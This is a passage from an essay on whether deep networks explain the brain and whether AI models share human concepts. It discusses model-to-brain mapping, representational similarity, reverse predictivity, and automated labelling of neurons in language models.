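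Chirimuuta argues that better tools for looking inside networks would not remove the trade-off. Even if we could write down the function a network has learned, it would have so many nonlinear terms that we couldn't tell by looking at it how the neuron would respond. The argument covers only models of what neurons compute, such as encoding models and decoders.

Crook and Kästner agree that complex models are harder to understand. They object that scientists want to understand the brain, and that a model that is hard to understand might still help with that. They illustrate this with two scientists studying a behaviour that depends on five factors. Bob's model adds up two of the factors. He understands it perfectly, but its predictions are poor. Alice's model uses all five with different weights. She makes arithmetic mistakes and always forgets the fifth factor, but her predictions are still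 better than Bob's. Crook and Kästner conclude that Alice understands the behaviour better than Bob does, although she understands her model less well than he understands his.

The example shows that understanding a model is different from understanding the thing it represents. It doesn't show that Alice understands more, because it measures understanding by how well each scientist predicts, and the two sides disagree about whether good prediction amounts to understanding. An article in The Transmitter, *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, describes a transformer that learned to predict how planets move in simulated orbits without discovering the laws behind them. Someone using it would predict better than a student who knew Newton's laws but was bad at arithmetic, and most people would still say that the student understood more.

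Alice does know, as Bob doesn't, that five factors affect the behaviour and roughly how much each one matters. That is a better reason to say that she understands more, but it depends on her knowing what the parts of her model stand for. Someone with a trained network usually doesn't know this. Crook and Kästner accept that finding out takes work. They claim only that nothing in principle prevents it, and they seem to be right about that. Chirimuuta's examples show that the most accurate models are currently hard to understand, but a scientist who has worked out part of a complicated model can learn more from it than from a simple model that is wrong.

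The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it represents, which Sullivan calls *link uncertainty*, usually limits our understanding much more than the model's opacity does. We could understand a network completely and still not know whether the brain works that way.

### An unclear model or an unclear link

Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, argue that the question in their title is badly posed, because people who answer it differently are often answering different questions. They are a group of 9 philosophers and neuroscientists, including Craver, and they offer five guidelines. Each corresponds to a question on which the positions above differ:

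| Question | Where people differ |
|---|---|
| What counts as an explanation? | Kaplan and Craver require a match between causes. Chirimuuta asks what scientists come to understand. |
| What is the model supposed to explain? | Yamins and colleagues wanted to explain how monkey IT responds to objects. Bowers and colleagues want to explain how people recognise them, including their preference for shape. |
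| Which features of the model does anyone attribute to the brain? | Many researchers attribute the order of the layers to the brain, but not the way the network learns. |
| How much of the explanation does the model provide? | Suzuki and Sugawara place models on a scale. Some linguists treat language models as irrelevant, and others as replacements for existing theories. |
| What has to be intelligible, and to whom? | For Chirimuuta it is mainly the model, and for Sullivan mainly the link between the model and the brain. |

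Some of the disagreements disappear when we ask these questions separately. Yamins and colleagues could be right about IT's responses, and Bowers and colleagues could also be right that the same network explains human object recognition poorly. A model can also explain only part of something. Colaço and colleagues compare this to how eating a lot of ultra-processed food may partly explain a person's weight.

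The last question matters most for the black-box objection because it separates two problems that people often confuse. We can understand a network without understanding the *mapping* from it to the brain, or the reverse. The mapping here means the fitted weights and whatever reason we have to think they connect things that correspond.

In the two-clock example, an engineer can explain every part of the chip, and the six weights predict the wheel perfectly. The problem is the mapping from the chip to the clockwork, because the engineer can't tell from the circuit diagram or the weights which facts about the chip are also true of the clockwork.

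Nobody understands a monkey's brain, yet researchers regularly learn about human vision from monkeys. The mapping between the two brains has independent support, because humans and monkeys inherited their visual areas from a common ancestor. Guest and Martin make a similar point about analogies, using an example from the philosopher John Norton. If one sample of a chemical element melts at a certain temperature, we can assume that other samples will too, but we can't assume this for wax, because different waxes contain different substances. The inference about elements is justified by what we know about them, not by its logical form alone.

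A network and a brain have no common ancestor, so the best reason to draw inferences from one to the other is probably that both perform the same task on the same kinds of input, and perhaps face similar constraints. This makes it likely that both contain the information the task requires, just as two clocks with different mechanisms both keep track of seconds. It is much weaker evidence that they process that information in the same way.

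The two problems also call for different research. Colaço and colleagues suggest that progress in making AI systems transparent should encourage anyone worried about the model. For someone worried about the mapping, they think research into why networks generalise is more relevant, because it might show which features of the world produce the networks' successful predictions.

### Replacing one black box with another

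A network that predicts a brain is much easier to study than the brain itself, which partly answers the black-box objection that we now have two systems we don't understand instead of one. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that scientists uncover mechanisms by altering one part at a time to see what it contributes. *Mechanistic?* (2024) adds that we can do this rigorously in networks but not in a human brain. We can disable any unit, restore it and try the next one, or retrain a copy of the network on different data.

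Researchers have already examined parts of some networks this way. Crook and Kästner describe work on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. It uses more than 50,000 weights to detect curves, but these weights carry out an algorithm simple enough to describe in a few sentences. The researchers then rebuilt this part of the network by hand to check that they had understood it.

Comparing networks can also be informative when nobody fully understands any of them. In a study of working memory that Crook and Kästner discuss, Kozachkov and colleagues (2022) trained recurrent networks to remember items for a short time. Some of the networks had connections that changed briefly with use, as real synapses do, and others didn't. Both kinds coped with distractions, but those with changeable connections got worse more gradually when they lost connections, and their activity was more like that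 of the monkey prefrontal cortex. This suggests that such changes help the brain to remember. The evidence is limited because training could have made the networks differ in other ways, but it comes from comparing networks built to differ in one known respect rather than from a prediction score.

So the objection is too pessimistic about the model. In Thompson's example about hearing, the question is whether the auditory cortex codes the timing and frequency of a sound separately or jointly. We might now answer this for the network that best predicts the auditory cortex, but that would not answer it for the cortex itself. Even if the network codes them jointly, a network that codes them separately might predict the recordings equally well, because the regression can mix features. Further study of the first network could not rule this out.

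Two vision experiments show how uncertain the mapping between network layers and brain areas remains, even when researchers intervene. In *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics to predict and control brain responses*, Grujičić and Illari compare the V4 experiment by Bashivan and colleagues with a study by Sexton and Love (2022). Bashivan and colleagues matched V4 to the network in the usual order, where early layers correspond to early areas and late layers to late ones, and used the match to control neurons.

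Sexton and Love instead translated brain recordings into the format of one of a network's layers, put them in place of the layer's own activations, and checked whether the network could still name the object. If a brain area does the same job as a layer, its activity should work as a replacement. Recordings from every visual area, including the earliest, worked best in late layers. They think this is because later areas send signals back to earlier ones. Their method also favours activity that helps to name the object, even if most of an area's activity concerns simpler features.

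Both experiments go beyond a brain score, and both worked, but they imply different matches between network layers and brain areas. Grujičić and Illari conclude that networks have improved prediction and control but have not yet provided a mechanistic explanation of how we recognise objects. They suggest deciding in advance which brain area each layer should represent and building the network accordingly, so that researchers test one mapping instead of searching for the best fit.

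The objection is therefore mostly right about the mapping, though mostly wrong about the model. To answer it on the mapping, researchers have to find a mechanism in a network, predict what the brain should do if it has the same mechanism and what it should do if it has a different one, and test those predictions on the brain. Crook and Kästner recommend this kind of cycle, but they knew of only one case in which interpreting a network had led to a hypothesis about the brain. In that case, Willeke and colleagues (2023) generated the images that most strongly excited neurons in monkey V4 and found that they looked strikingly like the images that most strongly activated units in InceptionV1, with eye-like shapes, fur, grids and curves. They proposed using the network to predict how groups of V4 neurons respond to boundaries between colours, but the experiment on monkeys was still to come.

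## Comparing the insides of AI systems with human concepts

Researchers use neural networks to learn about the brain, but they also treat a network's similarity to brains or to human judgments as evidence that an AI system has concepts like ours. This matters for controlling such a system, because telling it not to deceive people will work as intended only if it has something close to our concept of deception.

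### What it takes to share a concept

Two systems can share a concept in at least three ways. They *sort* alike if they apply the concept to the same cases, for example if both count the same mushrooms as poisonous. They *place* it alike if it has similar neighbours in both, for example if "poisonous" is closer to "venomous" than to "tasty" in each. They *use* it alike if it plays a similar part in inference and action, for example if both conclude that someone who eats a poisonous mushroom may die, and plan accordingly.

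A system can meet one of these requirements without the others. For example, a printed list of poisonous mushrooms sorts them perfectly but draws no conclusions. Most people avoid poisonous mushrooms, while a murderer might pick one because it is poisonous, but both have the concept. Using a concept as we do therefore requires that it change what a system expects and how it pursues its goals, whatever those goals are. An AI system could share all our concepts and still pursue very different goals.

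Sorting roughly corresponds to the shared-information claim, which researchers can test with a linear readout. Placement roughly corresponds to the shared-geometry claim, which they can test with RSA. Neither method tests use, because neither involves changing something inside the system and measuring the effect.

### Concepts as positions

In the 1980s, the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in activation space, which has one axis for each unit or neuron. On this view, two people have similar concepts if those concepts occupy similar positions in their activation spaces.

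The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in *Holism* (1992) that we can compare positions only if we can compare the axes. The point (0.9, 0.2) in one network can't be compared with (0.9, 0.2) in another unless the axes stand for the same things in both. But deciding whether two axes stand for the same thing is the problem the theory was supposed to solve. Brains also differ in their number of neurons, so their spaces don't have the same number of axes.

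Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell responded with an experiment in *Content and cluster analysis* (2000). They trained small networks to name the colours of samples from measurements of reflected light. Some networks received the measurements in different numerical formats, and some had more hidden units than others, so their axes did not correspond. Laakso and Cottrell then correlated the distances between samples in one network with those in another, which is essentially what neuroscientists now call RSA. The networks had similar geometries. Churchland took this as an answer to the objection, because one can compare distances without knowing what any axis stands for.

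This is only a partial answer. Suppose a system represents twelve hues as evenly spaced points on a circle. If we turn the circle until red sits where green was, all the distances stay the same, so we can't tell from the distances which point is red. Another system could arrange the twelve notes of an octave in the same way. We know which point stands for red only because red samples produce it, so placement can't establish a shared concept without sorting. Laakso and Cottrell's networks had all learned to sort the samples alike, so the experiment shows that networks that sort alike can also place alike. Braun and colleagues later showed, with their elephant-shaped hidden layers, that such networks can also place samples differently.

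### The same concept in words and pictures

Most brain areas that researchers compare with language models respond to language, which makes it hard to tell whether they are responding to a concept or to the word for it. In *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) looked for areas that respond to a concept in whatever form it appears. They used fMRI recordings of 17 people thinking about 180 concepts, such as "bird" and "emotion", each presented as a sentence, a cloud of related words, and a picture.

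For each voxel, they averaged the responses to each concept within each format, which gave three lists of 180 numbers. The voxel's *semantic consistency* is the average correlation between the lists,

C = ⅓ [r(sentences, pictures) + r(sentences, clouds) + r(clouds, pictures)]

A voxel has a high C if, for example, it responds strongly to birds and weakly to art in all three formats. Voxels with a reliably high C clustered in three regions of the left hemisphere: one in the temporal lobe, one in the inferior frontal lobe, and one near the high-level visual areas on the underside of the brain.

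The team then predicted the recordings from 15 models, some trained only on text and some also on images. Across 360 areas of the cortex, the models predicted an area better the more often it contained consistent voxels. The correlation was 0.79 for sentences and 0.74 for word clouds. It was only 0.17 for pictures, because some visual areas that the models predicted well did not respond consistently to concepts. In the region near the visual areas, prediction accuracy correlated at 0.33 with consistency but at only 0.01 with how strongly a voxel preferred sentences to made-up words. The match there does not seem to depend on language processing in the usual sense.

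However, the concept's name appeared in all three formats, even next to the picture. A voxel that responds to the printed word, or to the reader silently pronouncing it, would also look consistent, and one of the regions lies next to an area that specialises in written words. Pictures without text would be a better test. Leakage is another possibility. If the fitting and test data contained different sentences about birds, the regression could learn each voxel's usual response to birds, which would help most in consistent voxels. But this can't explain the result for word clouds, where the team averaged the recordings to a single response per concept.

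Using RSA, Ryskina and colleagues also found that the models' arrangement of the 180 concepts matched that of these three regions better than chance. Adding the pictures improved the match for models that can process images. The study therefore provides some evidence for both sorting and placement, but none for use, because the participants only had to think about each word's meaning.

### Captions that predict a monkey's brain

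Language models can also predict brain activity when people look at photographs without any text. In *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) used fMRI recordings of eight people who each saw 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. Other people had written five captions for each photograph. The team gave these captions to a language model and averaged the resulting *embeddings*, the lists of numbers the model uses to represent a text, for each photograph. A weighted sum of these numbers predicted activity across the higher visual areas. A regression in the other direction predicted embeddings from brain activity well enough to pick, from 3.1 million captions, a fitting description of what a person had seen.

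The full captions matched the higher visual areas better than the names of the objects, the nouns alone, the verbs alone, or an average of separate embeddings for each word. But word order mattered little, because the embedding of a scrambled caption correlated at 0.91 with that of the original. The match seems to depend on which things appear together in a scene. Networks trained to produce the caption embeddings from the photographs also matched the higher visual areas better than otherwise identical networks trained to name the objects.

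The participants might have described the photographs to themselves, as Doerig and colleagues acknowledge. Monkeys can't do this, and Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025), in *Monkey See, Model Knew*, compared the two species using 1,000 of the same photographs. The scores are averages over models:

| Recorded area | Vision models | Language models, from captions |
|---|---|---|
| Human high-level visual cortex | 0.365 | 0.332 |
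| Macaque IT | 0.441 | 0.338 |
| Human early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.178 |
| Macaque V1 (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.107 |

Caption embeddings predicted macaque IT about as well as they predicted the human areas. Conwell and colleagues conclude that the match probably arises because people's descriptions of the world reflect the same visual regularities that the brain picks up, not because language shaped human vision.

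A model's embedding of "a child's birthday party" may help to predict how a monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex responds to a photograph of one, but the monkey presumably has no concept of a birthday. The model and the monkey's IT may have in common only that both represent scenes with cakes, candles and small faces as similar. We therefore shouldn't infer that a model has human concepts just because its embeddings help to predict human brain responses.

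### Dimensions behind similarity judgments

Similarity judgments are closer to concepts, because people making them decide which things belong together. The odd-one-out choices that Avitan and Golan used to test model recovery can also reveal what people base their decisions on. Researchers give each object a short list of non-negative numbers, one for each dimension, and adjust the lists until objects that score high on the same dimensions are the ones people treat as similar. Excluding negative numbers leaves much less freedom to rotate the dimensions. People can then often name a dimension from the objects that score highest on it, such as animals or things made of metal.

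Du, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million such choices from AI models about 1,854 objects. From these they recovered 66 dimensions that people could interpret and that grouped objects much as people do. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* applied a similar method to a vision network, with less encouraging results. Visual properties dominated the network's dimensions, whereas people relied more on what objects are and what they are for. The network's dimensions that seemed to have a clear meaning also differed substantially from the human ones when compared directly.

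The two results don't conflict, since a language model learns from text in which people constantly mention what resembles what, so its likeness to people is unsurprising. The model's choices are also behaviour, and show only how it answers questions about similarity. It could answer them correctly but rely on something else when it plans or gives advice.

### Whether models converge

The evidence so far concerns particular models, but *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers a general reason to expect likeness. It proposes that as models become more capable, they converge on one statistical representation of the world, whatever their architecture and whether they learn from text or images. Pictures and sentences are both evidence about the same reality, like the shadows in Plato's cave. A model that has to do many things well has fewer ways to represent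 that reality, and larger models are better able to find the ones that work. If this is right, brains might converge on the same representation.

Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models by using captioned pictures and measuring how much an item's nearest neighbours in one model overlap with those in the other. With ten nearest neighbours per item in a set of 1,000, two unrelated models would share about 1% of them by chance. The overlap rose as language models improved, but the highest score was only about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is a strong match obscured by noise or a weak match.

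Later work has narrowed the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the size of large models had inflated the earlier scores in two ways. Wider layers raise some similarity measures even when the activations are unrelated, as in the CKA example with random units, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the highest score. The remedy is to recompute the score many times with the items randomly re-paired, and to count only the similarity that exceeds these shuffled scores. After this correction, the evidence that the models' overall geometry converges largely disappeared, but the models still placed many of the same items close together.

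According to the summary of this result in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the models did not increasingly agree about how far away those neighbours are. Two models may therefore both put "poisonous" next to "venomous" but differ about how either relates to "illegal" or "unfair". The paper proposes also measuring relations and distances separately across the whole set of items. Agreement about neighbours also depends on the number of items. Among 1,000 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a spaniel are probably other dogs, but among a million they are other spaniels, so the models have to agree about much finer distinctions. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) examines convergence between text and images at that larger scale.

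The remaining agreement may reflect internet training data more than reality, since vision and language models learn from overlapping data, as Conwell and colleagues point out. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared networks that draw the same picture. Some had neatly separated parts, while others, trained in the usual way, had tangled internal structure. Good performance alone evidently doesn't guarantee a particular internal organisation.

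### A brain score runs one way

A network can get a high brain score even if most of it has no counterpart in the brain, because the score only measures how well the network predicts the brain's responses. Suppose a brain area's responses vary along 50 independent dimensions, and a network has the same 50 plus another 950 that the area lacks. A regression from the network to the area gives the 950 no weight and predicts the area perfectly. If we predict the network's 1,000 dimensions from the area, we predict 50 perfectly and the other 950 not at all, so the average score is 5%.

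Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, ran this reverse test on recordings from monkey IT. The stimuli were 1,320 images of ten kinds of object and 300 more in other styles, including outlines and drawings. Good vision networks explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons' responses, but they often contained units whose activity could not be predicted from the neurons at all. In York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), Kar concludes that networks solve visual tasks partly by using internal strategies that the brain may not use.

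The earlier caution about unrecorded neurons applies here, but predictions between two monkeys had the same limitation and were equally good in both directions. Sampling is therefore less likely to explain the difference, though a unit without a counterpart in IT might still have one elsewhere in the brain. How well IT predicts a unit also seems to matter for behaviour. In *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), Muzellec and Kar report that the units IT predicted best were better than the worst-predicted units at predicting which objects people and monkeys can tell apart.

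Training can change the balance between the forward and reverse scores. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* describes an experiment with a penalty that concentrated a layer's variance in fewer principal components, which lowered its effective dimensionality. The reverse score rose from 12% to 29%, and the combined score from about 20% to 31%. By the formula for the combined score, these figures imply that the forward score fell from roughly 60% to roughly 33%, a bigger loss than the "modest reductions" in the paper's abstract suggest. A layer with fewer dimensions gives the neurons less to predict, so its reverse score can rise for that reason alone, much as high dimensionality can inflate a network's forward score.

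### Finding a human concept inside a model

The direction of the test matters for AI safety because of the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which the researcher John Wentworth has developed. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but temperature, pressure and volume are enough for most predictions about it, so any system that needs those predictions has a reason to represent those three quantities. According to the hypothesis, much of the world can be summarized in this way, most systems that learn about the world will find these summaries, and many human concepts are among them.

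If so, an advanced AI system should contain something close to our concepts of a tree, a person or perhaps a lie, and people could look for them. The problem of locating human concepts in a model is called *ontology identification*. The natural abstraction hypothesis doesn't require full convergence, since a model could contain all our concepts among many others. The network with 950 extra dimensions would satisfy the hypothesis.

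We can test whether such a model contains human concepts by using it to predict human responses. To find out whether it also relies on concepts that people lack, we have to predict in the other direction, from human responses to the model's internal activity, and examine the activity left unexplained. A model can have a high brain score even if much of its activity is unexplained, and a system could use that activity for much of its planning.

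A linear readout can predict a human concept accurately without finding the model's representation of it, even when the model has one. Suppose we fit a readout to distinguish lies from honest statements in a set of examples. If the lies are mostly about crimes, the readout may detect talk of crime instead. It would then sort the examples correctly but fail on a lie about the weather. To test whether the model uses the readout's direction to represent lying, we would have to change the activations along that direction and check whether the model starts or stops treating a statement as a lie.

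Most of the evidence, including the strongest, is also about visible objects and scenes, where the safety problem is easiest. Conwell and colleagues cite findings that language models' ability to predict visual cortex activity doesn't extend to descriptions of events or to more abstract features of an image. These studies don't show that models represent consent or fairness as people do.

### Grading labels by prediction

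Researchers now often use one language model to describe what the parts of another represent. The describing model reads passages that strongly activate a neuron and proposes a label, such as "mentions of Colorado". To grade the label, researchers give a model only the label and some new text, have it predict how active the neuron will be, and compare the predictions with the real activations.

This is the same inference as in an encoding model, with the label in place of the network's features and the neuron in place of the voxel. A good prediction counts as evidence about what the neuron represents. The same problems follow. A label can predict well because it describes something that merely accompanies what the neuron responds to. Labels are also written in human language, so a neuron that matches no human concept will get the nearest human label, and only a poor score would reveal the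 mismatch.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested labels for neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in several ways. In one test, a judge model given a neuron's label could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. At that accuracy, most of the judge's picks can still be wrong if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose it fires in 1 of every 100 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. Of 10,000 passages, the judge will correctly pick 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but also wrongly pick 495 of the 9,900 that don't, so only 16% of its picks will be right. Random text is also an easy comparison, because the label "US states" would do almost as well as "Colorado" even if the neuron responded only to Colorado.

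Their other tests go beyond sorting and are harder to pass. In one, the simulation had to work inside the model, where they replaced a neuron's activations with values simulated word by word from its label. For strong activations, this restored 73% of the maximum performance that the simulation could have restored. They also used the labels to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), much as Bashivan and colleagues had created images to drive neurons in V4.

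Such checks are necessary because a convincing explanation is easy to produce. In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner and found voxels that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. This happened because the analysis tested many voxels without correcting for chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that common methods for interpreting networks can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives. For example, text about Utah could help test whether a label should be "Colorado" or "US states".

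A label may also describe what activates a neuron when it should describe the neuron's effect on the model's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in a Llama model that makes the word "John" more likely both in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. The neuron seems to mix two unrelated subjects if judged only by what activates it, even though it has the same simple effect on the output in both cases.

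### Single neurons and rotation

For years, many researchers thought that individual neurons were the wrong place to look for concepts. According to the theory of *superposition*, a network that represents more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. In 2023, an automated labelling project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

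Cammarata disputes this in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job in the model Qwen3-32B. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many neurons whose uses look unrelated seem to have developed each use from the previous one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

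Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be to be ignored. Shone and Dunlap, working in a programme run by the AI company Anthropic, used a different test and reached a compatible result. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

Readable neurons aren't enough to make a model readable, though. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Someone following a single step of a large model may therefore have to read a great many neurons.

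If single neurons do mainly represent one thing each, most comparisons with the brain discard this information. Suppose one neuron responds to the *Titanic* with activation a, and another responds to home repairs with activation b. We can rotate the space so that the two neurons output (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Each neuron now responds to both subjects, so someone inspecting it would struggle to tell what it represents. But RSA with Euclidean distances, CKA and regression all ignore rotation, so their scores would not change. A network with one concept per neuron could therefore match a brain just as well as a network that spreads every concept across all its neurons.

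This reopens the dispute about axes. Laakso and Cottrell compared networks by distances and ignored the axes, which was sensible if the axes were arbitrary. If neurons have stable roles, researchers could also try to pair neurons that have the same role in two models, then test whether the paired neurons are used in the same way. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap show that such testing is practical within a single model. They chose neurons partly by their automated descriptions and used them to steer the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

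Extending this to people is much harder because pairing individual units failed even between two brains in tests by Thobani and colleagues. An fMRI voxel also pools too many cells to show whether any one of them has a single function. Researchers would need to record many single neurons in a person, change the activity of those neurons, and observe what the person then concludes or does.
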